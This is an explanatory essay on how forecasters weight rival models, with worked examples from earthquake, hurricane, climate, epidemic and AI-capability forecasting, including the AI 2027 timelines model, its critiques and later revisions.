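Mixtures of the earthquake models TripleS and DBM performed better as the weight on TripleS rose to 0.95, but the forecast failed badly when TripleS received all the weight. TripleS forecast most earthquakes better than DBM did, but it had ruled out a few that occurred. With a weight of 0.05 on DBM, the mixture's log-likelihood for any earthquake can be at most 3 lower than DBM's, compared with up to 691 lower for TripleS alone. The weighting rules that relied most on total log-likelihood gave TripleS almost no weight because of its score on a single earthquake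 the year before.

Taroni and colleagues did not test equal weights in 2010, but their results put a lower limit on how well equal weights would have done. The log-likelihood of a mixture is a concave function of its weights, so between any two points its graph never falls below the straight line joining them. With equal weights of 0.5, the log-likelihood must therefore have been at least about −530, which would have beaten three of the four rules.

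The betting rule also came first in 2011 and 2012, and plain score averaging came second. Taroni and colleagues conclude, as a rule of thumb, that the choice of weighting scheme is not dramatically important. That is hard to reconcile with the 2010 results, in which the best and worst rules were 99 apart and two of the four did worse than a single newer model that was not in the mixture. The results from all four years fit a milder conclusion, that mixtures usually beat single models but rules that react strongly to a short record are most likely to lose that advantage.

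### Italy's operational forecast

Italy has run an earthquake forecasting system for its civil protection authorities since 2009. Every day, three models estimate how many earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more will strike each of 8,993 map cells in the coming week, and the system combines their forecasts by score averaging.

*Ensemble Earthquake Forecasting With a Logistic Regression Model* (Herrmann and Marzocchi, 2021) proposed choosing the weights that make the combination as skilful as possible, which is also the aim of stacking. The method records a 1 for each cell and week with an earthquake and a 0 for the rest, then fits a regression that predicts these outcomes from the three models' rates. *Maximizing the forecasting skill of an ensemble model* (Herrmann and Marzocchi, 2023) reported that the resulting ensemble performed significantly better than the best single model, and better still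 when the weights were fitted only to recent data.

The same two researchers and three statisticians later re-examined the forecasts. In *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024), they scored all five on 5,514 days between 2005 and 2020, with lower scores indicating better forecasts.

| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Regression weights | 2.69 |
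| Best single model | 2.71 |
| Score averaging | 2.73 |
| Second single model | 2.80 |
| Third single model | 3.02 |

The combination with regression weights still ranked first, but its lead over the best single model was no longer significant. If the two were equally good, a lead at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Brehmer and colleagues also show that CSEP's usual comparison test miscalculates the variance, so some earlier claims of significance in this field may not hold. When the forecasts were scored by squared error instead, which emphasizes large expected counts, the best single model beat both combinations.

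The lead is 0.053 in log score per earthquake, so the combination gave the observed earthquakes about 5% more probability on average. If that advantage continued, it would take about 30 years of data in all to reach the usual 5% level of significance. Because earthquakes cluster, a fifteen-year test provides less evidence than its length suggests. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*, Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues (2023) counted 172 target earthquakes between 2013 and May 2020, on only 107 days. Many belonged to one sequence in central Italy that began in August 2016, so a test of weights over that period largely measures which model forecast that sequence best.

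This suggests using different weights during a sequence and in quiet times. Herrmann and Marzocchi (2025) did so in *Ontological ensemble modelling to account for different kinds of uncertainties*, and the combination's gain over the best model was 56% larger than with their earlier weights. Like the original fits of the Californian hybrids, this test used past data, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on new earthquakes.

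### Experts and Atlantic hurricanes

Risk Management Solutions (RMS) sells models that insurers use to price hurricane cover. After the destructive seasons of 2004 and 2005, it stopped relying on the average landfall rate since 1900 and began to forecast the rate for the next five years. In October 2005 it brought four hurricane scientists together in Bermuda for the first of a series of expert elicitations.

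RMS showed its experts several statistical models of US hurricane landfalls, along with the landfall rate each model implied, and asked them to divide weight among the models. Some models used the long-run average, some used only the active years since 1995, and some linked hurricanes to sea surface temperatures. In March 2006 RMS published landfall rates for 2006 to 2010. The rate for major hurricanes (category 3 or higher) was about a third above the long-run average. The company's estimate of annual insured losses rose by about 40% for the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast.

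Four hurricanes then struck the United States in five years, none of them major. The long-run average for five years is eight or nine, three of them major. The next major hurricane to make landfall there was Harvey, in August 2017.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies disaster losses, criticised such forecasts in *United States Hurricane Landfalls and Damages* (2009). He argued that with so many prediction methods available, some will beat the long-run average by luck, and it may take decades to tell luck from skill. He advised decision makers to start from the long-run average and state any adjustments openly. An insurer would then know how much of its price came from the historical record and how much from judgment.

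The company argued in its defence that anyone who uses the long-run average is also making a forecast. They are assuming that the next five years will resemble the past century, even though the Atlantic had been more active than average since 1995. This is a reasonable argument for considering other models, but it does not show that anyone could tell which of them to give weight to.

The quiet years are weaker evidence against the experts than they seem. If major landfalls follow a Poisson process, with 0.6 a year under the long-run average and 0.8 under the raised rate, the probability of five years without one is e⁻³, or 5%, under the long-run average and e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, under the raised rate. Five such years are unlikely at either rate, and they favour the long-run average by only 2.7 to 1. If RMS had kept the raised rate for all 11 seasons from 2006 to 2016, the odds would still have reached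 only 9 to 1.

The episode also doesn't show whether the experts' weights or the choice of models raised the forecast rate. If most of the models put the rate above the long-run average, equal weights would have raised it too. A fair test of the experts would compare their mixture with an equally weighted mixture of the same models, but the two forecasts would probably be too close for five years of landfalls to show which was better. The confidence approach to hurricane models avoids choosing one set of weights, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to gather evidence.

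### Climate models

Climate scientists must wait even longer to test their forecasts, which often concern the end of the century. They can check a model against past climate, but a good match may be partly luck, because natural fluctuations over a few decades can push the real climate towards one model's curve and away from another's.

Andreas Weigel and colleagues studied model weighting in *Risks of Model Weighting in Multimodel Climate Projections* (2010). Because the outcomes of real projections are not yet known, they used a simple mathematical model in which each projection's error has a part shared by all the models and a part of its own, and the climate also fluctuates unpredictably. The equal-weight average beat single models on average, and the best possible weights improved on it further. But finding those weights requires knowing each model's skill and the size of the shared error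 and the natural fluctuations. Weights based on wrong estimates of these quantities did worse on average than equal weights. When natural fluctuations were large, the loss from bad weights could exceed the gain from perfect ones.

This result concerns an idealised climate, so it does not show how often real weights are bad. Weigel and colleagues still accepted leaving out a model known to lack an essential mechanism.

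Later work has tried to weight models by independence as well as performance. Let Dᵢ be the distance between model i and observations, and Sᵢⱼ the distance between models i and j. The weight of model i is then proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σⱼ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

where the sum covers all the other models. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how close counts as close. If a model has an exact copy and no other near relatives, the bottom of the fraction is 2 for each of the pair, so together they get the weight of one model. This deals with near-duplicates by a stated rule, where a panel would have to judge which models are related.

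Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied the scheme to 33 climate models in *Reduced Global Warming from CMIP6 Projections When Weighting Models by Performance and Independence* (2020). Under a high-emissions scenario, the weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1°C to 3.7°C, mainly because some of the models that warm most had simulated faster warming in recent decades than was observed. To test the method, they treated the output of an older model as if it were the real world and checked whether the weights improved the forecast of that model's future. This test can reveal weights that favor some models too strongly, but not an error that the older models share with the newer ones.

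### Epidemics: many outcomes, unstable skill

COVID-19 forecasters had far more feedback, because new figures for cases and deaths arrived every week in every state. Dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them and, as Wadsworth and colleagues note, ran for more than 100 consecutive weeks. If fitted weights can outperform the alternatives anywhere in hazard forecasting, they should do so here.

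In *Comparing Trained and Untrained Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths in the United States* (2023), Evan Ray and colleagues compared trained ensembles, which weight each team by its recent accuracy, with untrained ones, which treat all teams alike. They concluded that an untrained median of all the teams' forecasts was a good choice for public health officials. Teams' relative accuracy changed over time, so the best forecaster one month could easily be mediocre in the next wave. Some teams also occasionally submitted forecasts that were badly out of line with the reported data, and such outliers affect a mean much more than a median. Trained weights could help where some teams had a stable record of doing well.

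*Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared the same two approaches for computer models, human forecasters and a combination of the two called a chimeric ensemble. When missing forecasts were filled in one way, performance-based weights improved the computer models' forecasts of US deaths, made little difference to the chimeric ensemble's and worsened the human forecasters'. When missing forecasts were filled in another way, the weights improved the human and chimeric forecasts of deaths and worsened the computer models'. The advantage of performance-based weights is therefore unreliable, because it depends on how missing forecasts are filled in.

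Data may still be useful for setting weights, but the epidemic results show that the number of outcomes matters less than whether past skill persists. Seismologists have the opposite difficulty, because a fault may produce no large earthquake in a century even though its physics changes little over that time.

### How long a test of a rare event takes

Suppose one model puts the annual chance of a damaging flood at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 300, that one of them is right, and that years are independent. Each year without a damaging flood shifts the odds toward the low-rate model by a factor of 1.007, so it would take 446 such years in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1. A single flood shifts the odds toward the high-rate model by a factor of 3, which cancels the evidence from 164 years without one.

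An analyst could instead wait for a fixed period, count the floods and choose a model based on whether the count reaches a threshold. The table gives the shortest period that keeps the chance of choosing the wrong model below a set level, whichever model is true.

| Chance of a wrong choice, at most | Years needed | Choose the high-rate model if floods number at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 430 | 3 |
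| 10% | 930 | 6 |
| 5% | 1,570 | 10 |

Few places have written records that long. Combining sites helps, which is why CSEP expanded worldwide. Thirty independent sites with the same two rival rates would provide 1,570 years of evidence in about 52 years. But the sites have to be comparable, and a single storm or earthquake sequence that strikes several of them provides less evidence than several separate events.

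Different weights are even harder to tell apart than different models. If an expert gives the high-rate model a weight of 0.3, the mixture's annual probability is 0.0053, compared with 0.0067 under equal weights. If the high-rate model is true and nobody revises the weights, equal weights beat the expert's weights by an average of only 0.0009 in log score per year, and the expected lead takes about 3,300 years to reach 20 to 1.

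Tests on smaller, more frequent earthquakes, like those in California and Italy, are quicker, but their results may not carry over to large earthquakes. Zaccagnino and Sornette add that hazard models often stay in use because nobody has formally rejected them, since the large earthquakes needed to do so are too rare.

No single record, however long, can show whether an expert's weight was sensible. After 1,570 years, the analyst would know fairly well which flood model was right, but a model that deserved a weight of 0.3 may well turn out to be the right one. Checking the experts requires many separate questions with known answers. An analyst would need about 60 such questions to distinguish experts whose 0.3-weighted models are right 30% of the time from experts whose 0.3-weighted models are right half the time, with a 5% chance of error either way.

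## Expert weights in forecasts of AI capability

The advanced AI milestones whose dates forecasters most want to predict have not happened yet, so there are no past outcomes to tune the weights on. Several forecasters have therefore set weights by judgment, and a few have published their weights and reasons, then publicly revised them.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra compared it with six quantities drawn from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

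| Anchor | Computation needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain performs from birth to adulthood | 0.05 |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-like neural network that gets quick feedback on each task | 0.20 |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with slower feedback | 0.30 |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with very slow feedback | 0.15 |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 0.10 |
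| Evolution | What all animal brains performed over the course of evolution | 0.10 |

These weights add up to 0.90. Cotra kept the other 0.10 for the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough, which left some room for models missing from the list. The estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ operations for the lifetime anchor to about 10⁴¹ for evolution. Her median date was 2050, according to a history of such forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

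Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. That estimate affects every anchor, so changing the weights could not have removed the error. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computation would become. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over ten years, training would become 14 times as efficient at the first rate and 59,000 times as efficient at the second. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

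In 2023, staff at the research group Epoch AI assigned weights to other people's published forecasts. The table shows the weights for five forecasts based on judgment.

| Forecast of transformative AI | Weight | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
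| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
| Ajeya Cotra's personal view | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 2060 |
| Weighted combination | | 25% | 57% | 2045 |

Equal weights would have given 53% by 2050, so the staff's preferences moved the result by only four percentage points. The choice between human judgment and explicit models mattered much more. Epoch AI's weighted combination of a separate group of model-based forecasts gave 27% by 2050 and a median of 2089.

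Epoch AI also used a different formula for each group, with a linear pool for the models and a weighted geometric average of odds for the judgments. For a yes-or-no event, that average is the same as the logarithmic pool. The choice made almost no difference for the judgments, since a linear pool with the same weights also gives 57% by 2050.

### Two measures and four kinds of curve

By 2025 forecasters had better data than comparisons with the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives them software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In early 2025 the 80% horizon of a leading system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 15 minutes. The 50% horizon is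 typically about five times as long.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates AI systems on a single scale, estimated from their results on many benchmarks. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a current value of 161 and a growth rate of 15 points a year. Points on this scale don't correspond to any amount of human work, so a forecaster has to decide separately what score a milestone requires.

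Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every T months, after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

A simple formula for superexponential growth multiplies the length of each doubling by a fixed factor r below 1 to get the length of the next. The time needed for n doublings is then

T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If the first doubling of the horizon takes time T and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, where r is below 1, then any number of doublings takes no longer than T/(1 − r) in total. With r = 0.9, this limit is ten times the length of the first doubling, and the horizon becomes infinite at the end of that period. If r is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and growth is subexponential, though the horizon still has no upper limit.

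Growth that levels off has a ceiling. Forecasters often model it with a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows as it approaches the ceiling. Scores on any test with a maximum must eventually level off. Forecasters can learn very little about where the ceiling is from data on the early part of the curve.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. The scenario's dates came from *Timelines Forecast*, in which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) and forecasters from the company FutureSearch predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

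Their simpler method extends METR's trend. It starts from the 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months, and runs until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland's median for that requirement was 10 years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times. In each run it draws the uncertain quantities from distributions that the forecasters chose, and draws the type of growth according to these weights:

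| Type of growth | Change in each successive doubling | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | None | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Superexponential | 10% shorter | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Subexponential | 10% longer | 0.10 | 0.10 |

None of the three levels off, so that possibility had a weight of zero in this part of the forecast.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for their weight on superexponential growth. METR's data showed a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with 7 months since 2019, although they noted that the recent figure was based on few data points. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is a smaller step in difficulty than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. If AI systems are similar, later doublings should be easier.

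These are post-data weights. The recent speed-up raised the weight on the superexponential curve, and it also helped to shorten the starting doubling time from 7 months to 4.5 for all three curves. The shorter doubling time is reasonable for the superexponential curve, which implies a short doubling time by now. It is harder to justify for the exponential curve, because if growth has been exponential since 2019, the speed-up is mostly noise and the doubling time should be nearer 7 months.

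The choice of curve matters most when the requirement is high. The next table uses the median starting values and leaves out everything else in the model, including any speed-up from AI systems doing AI research.

| Type of growth | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 29 | 37 |
| Exponential | 45 | 73 |
| Subexponential | 71 | 168 |

The 10-year requirement is 80 times as long as the shorter one. Meeting it adds over two years to the forecast under exponential growth but only eight months under superexponential growth. Someone who puts a lot of weight on the superexponential curve can therefore be very unsure how capable a superhuman coder must be and still expect one soon.

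### How the weights drive the result

Suppose the chance of reaching some milestone by a given date is 10% under exponential growth, 60% under superexponential growth and 2% under subexponential growth. These figures are invented, but the weights are Lifland's:

0.45 × 10% + 0.45 × 60% + 0.10 × 2% = 32%

Jurkovic's weights give 29%. A forecaster who thinks the steady trend will probably continue might choose weights of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, which give 12%. All three forecasters have the same data and curves.

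The superexponential curve accounts for 85% of Lifland's total, much as the high-rate model accounted for most of the hazard in the town with two models of damaging shaking. Each 0.1 of weight moved from exponential to superexponential growth raises the total by five percentage points. The 12% forecast favours exponential growth by about 17 to 1. Someone who started with Lifland's weights would reach that ratio only if the data were about 17 times as likely under exponential growth as under superexponential growth.

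One way to deal with this is to publish the forecast under several sets of weights. Kumar and Manning (2025) did so in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which forecasts how many AI models will exceed the training-compute thresholds used in regulation. They expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Their main forecast weights two growth rates at 0.25 and 0.75.

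### A final forecast outside the mixture

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from a forecast of when AI systems will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for each gap between such tasks and real work, such as handling very large codebases or working without clear feedback. Most of the estimates for these gaps are intuitive. Lifland gave this method much more weight than the extension of METR's trend.

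The forecasters then gave an "all-things-considered" date, which allowed for influences outside the models.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon method, median | Benchmarks and gaps, median | All things considered, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | None | 2032 | 2033 |

The median of a mixture of two forecasts never falls outside the range between their medians, so no weighting of Lifland's two methods could have produced 2030. His last step was to add a judgment that both models were probably too early, and this moved his date at least as much as the choice between methods did.

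Such a judgment can still be good. Flaws in this model soon came to light, and Lifland later wrote that he was glad he had pushed his date back to account for the unknown flaws that models tend to have.

### An objection to the superexponential curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the forecast. It mainly criticized the superexponential curve, which received 40–45% of the weight. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, near the end of 2028. That date doesn't depend on how capable AI systems are at the start.

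Another reader tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The change adds 36 doublings. These would take over 13 years under exponential growth, but they add only eight months under the formula's superexponential curve, with the median values and a 10-year requirement.

The physicist also fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's data, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reaches an infinite horizon and the other reaches a horizon of a few months. The Challenger problem therefore recurs within a single branch of the forecast. "Superexponential" describes a family of curves, so giving that branch a weight of 0.45 does not determine what it predicts. Lifland and Jurkovic picked one curve from the family and gave the 10% figure no uncertainty.

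Other objections concerned parts of the model that all the curves shared. AI systems sped up research in every run, so even the "exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially. A coding error made this speed-up too large midway through the forecast. The write-up of the benchmarks-and-gaps method included a logistic curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen. The curve's ceiling of about 2.0 was also an assumption, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached the required score of 1.5.

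The critic declined to offer a rival forecast, saying it would probably be very shaky too, and advised people to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Those who reject a single set of weights for earthquake hazard take a similar position.

### The forecasters' reply

The AI Futures Project had already changed the model in May 2025, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland replaced the fixed weight on superexponential growth with a schedule that gave a 25% chance that growth was superexponential from the start, rising as the horizon lengthened. He also treated the rate at which doubling times shorten as uncertain. The schedule made the median date from the time-horizon method five months later, and a better treatment of diminishing returns to research made it 13 months later.

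The project published its full answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in late 2025. It acknowledged the coding error, which had made the median about nine months too early. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

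The forecasters still defended superexponential growth, and now thought it had deserved a weight of more than 45%. Their main argument was that an AI system far better than people at every coding task would succeed at tasks of any length, and so would have an infinite time horizon. If AI reaches that level after a finite amount of progress, growth in the time horizon must at some point become faster than exponential. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another.

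The first argument is strong evidence about how the trend ends, if such a system is possible and its success rate would not keep falling with task length. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. The forecasters acknowledged this possibility but thought a gradual change more likely. They also agreed that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence, so they now based their weight mainly on theory.

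They answered the nanosecond example by saying that the doubling time is tied to a level of capability, not a calendar date. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, so that the curve reaches 15 minutes with the same doubling time as before. This removes the absurd result, but it also means that anyone who changes one input of the model has to consider the others, as with Livermore's earthquake rates.

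Lifland also tried a safeguard that few hazard panels use. He wrote down how hard he thought each doubling would be, without knowing what his answers implied for the curve. His answers implied that the curve bent too sharply at short horizons. He found no better formula that was as simple, so he kept the old one and adjusted it to make the curve bend slightly less.

### From a list of curves to a parameter

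At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that sets the shape of growth with a parameter, d, instead of drawing one of three named curves. The model's horizon depends on effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in software. Each doubling of the horizon requires d times as many orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute as the previous doubling. The horizon grows exponentially if d is 1, superexponentially if d is lower and subexponentially if d is higher. Lifland's median for d was 0.92.

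This replaces a list of rival models with one larger model, a remedy some statisticians recommend for Bayesian model averaging. It removes the gap between the exponential curve and the curve on which each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, since every value in between is now possible. But the distribution still contains weights, because the share of it below 1 is the weight on superexponential growth. The shape of the distribution matters too. With d at 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times the progress that the first doubling needed, and with d at 0.98 it takes 50 times.

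The new model's main milestone is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, calculated that replacing his superexponential trend with an exponential one would delay the milestone by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date moved up to 2030. He preferred the superexponential trend on theoretical grounds.

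The change from the old model to the new one was even larger. With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon method gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth. The new model gave December 2031. Of the five years between the first and last of these dates, the project attributed about

- two years to a smaller effect of AI on AI research before the milestone
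- one year to slower growth in computation and staff
- one year to the need for computation to run experiments
- one year to updated parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend

Most of this came from assumptions that all the old curves shared. As with Cotra's anchors, anyone arguing about the weights would have missed that larger problem.

The forecasters still made the final adjustments by judgment. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions.

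### Three yardsticks and three forecasters

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that new results had moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by a new system, Claude Opus 4.6.

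Claude Opus 4.6 affected the forecast both as a point on METR's trend and as a reason to lower the target. The lower target alone shortens the forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or six months. Lowering it is legitimate if the forecaster learned something from using the system that its measured horizon did not capture. But if he was impressed by the same long tasks that METR had measured, he counted them twice.

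By August the forecasters were less satisfied with the time horizon, because they could not agree on what horizon an automated coder would need or how far the trend would bend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to locate the milestone. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the model mixed the results.

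They gave the most weight to uplift. The simplest version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The starting value is uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 suggested an uplift of 4. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low. With the other settings unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a date in autumn 2027 and an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029. Even within the favoured method, a single disputed measurement can therefore move the date by more than a year and a half.

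All three methods gave similar dates, so the weights on them made little difference. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but it is a modest reason because the methods share the rest of the AI Futures Model and the same people chose the settings for each. The forecasters acknowledged in a footnote that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. They had tried to choose settings before looking at results, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his settings.

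Disagreement between the forecasters was larger. Their final percentiles for the automated coder were as follows.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Publishing the three separately follows the National Academies panel's advice for earthquake experts.

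The model gave Brendan Halstead a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. As a last adjustment, he lowered this to 60% because it felt too confident. This is equivalent to giving a weight of one seventh to an unnamed model in which the milestone does not arrive by then. That weight resembles the 0.10 that Cotra set aside in 2020.

### Filtering the simulations

In November 2026 the forecasters changed these forecasts because of a single new estimate. They concluded from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at less than 4%.

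They responded with several forecasts of a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extension of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
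| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the growing speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027, if AI can keep accelerating its own software development |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These six pieces of evidence are not independent. Two of them use the same self-reported speed-ups, at least in one version, and a third relies on Anthropic's own figures. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Giving all six equal weight would create the same near-duplicate problem that seismologists have with related ground-motion models.

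For the filtered model, the forecasters kept their existing distributions for all the settings, ran the model many times, and based the new forecast only on the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by the right amount in November 2026.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 runs have settings that produce early acceleration, and 40% of these match the estimate, compared with 1% of the other 9,500. The filter keeps 200 early-acceleration runs and 95 others, so the share of early-acceleration runs rises from 5% to 68%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, with a prior of 0.05 and a Bayes factor of 40. Statisticians call this kind of filtering approximate Bayesian computation, and Mosca and colleagues used a version of it on simulated earthquake catalogues.

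A fixed rule determines how much the evidence changes the forecast, as in Bayesian model averaging. When Lifland and colleagues added a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the model's dates became later.

A strict filter closely matches Bayes' theorem only if the estimate is accurate. METR thought that Anthropic's overall progress was about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and its division of the credit between AI and other causes was also a guess. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance to a true speed-up of 1.2 and a 10% chance to one of 1.7, and an estimate of 1.7 is three times as likely if the true speed-up is 1.7 as if it is 1.2. Given that estimate, a strict filter puts all the weight on 1.7, while Bayes' theorem, allowing for error in the estimate, puts only 25% there.

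Filtering also assumes that the model's structure is correct. It can select the runs that fit best, but it cannot produce a future the model cannot simulate. An observation with a prior chance of less than 4% may mean that an unlikely set of values was right or that the model was wrong. The forecasters looked for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusion.

### The last judgment

The final forecasts in November were again all-things-considered judgments. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance that one would arrive before 2029. The forecasters named METR's assessment as the largest single influence.

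This step is not Bayesian conditioning, because the forecasters did not calculate their answer from how probable METR's estimate would be if the milestone arrived in 2027 and how probable it would be otherwise. The same estimate set the filter, supported the extrapolations from recent progress and shaped the forecasters' general impressions, so they could have counted it more than once without noticing.

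Unlike the filter, forecasters who had just seen the model assign a low probability to what happened could also use their judgment to trust it less and look to methods that do not depend on it.

Readers can check such a judgment in the same way as any other post-data weight. Suppose a forecaster put the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 at 25% in August and 60% in November. The odds have risen from 1:3 to 3:2, which implies that the new evidence favours the earlier date by a factor of 4.5. The forecaster can then say whether METR's estimate is 4.5 times as likely if the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 as if it arrives later, or whether something else changed as well.

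## What the data on AI progress say about the weights

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project came to rely mainly on theory when deciding how much weight to give superexponential growth. If better data showed that some curves fit the record clearly better than others, a forecaster could in principle score each curve and calculate the weights from the scores, as Bayesian model averaging (BMA) and stacking do. Several researchers tried this in 2026 or supplied components for it.

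### Four curves with the same past

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the results of METR's software tasks. Moss's model gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, and predicts success from the gap between them. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, so if ability rises linearly over time, the time horizon grows exponentially. Moss fitted this straight line and three other curves for ability: a quadratic, which makes the time horizon grow superexponentially; a power law, which can curve upward or downward; and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling.

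All four fit the past data about equally well. The table shows when each reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years. Moss used 125 years as a possible requirement for the AI Futures Project's automated coder.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon: mean (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
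| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-shaped | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss warns that these intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as known exactly.

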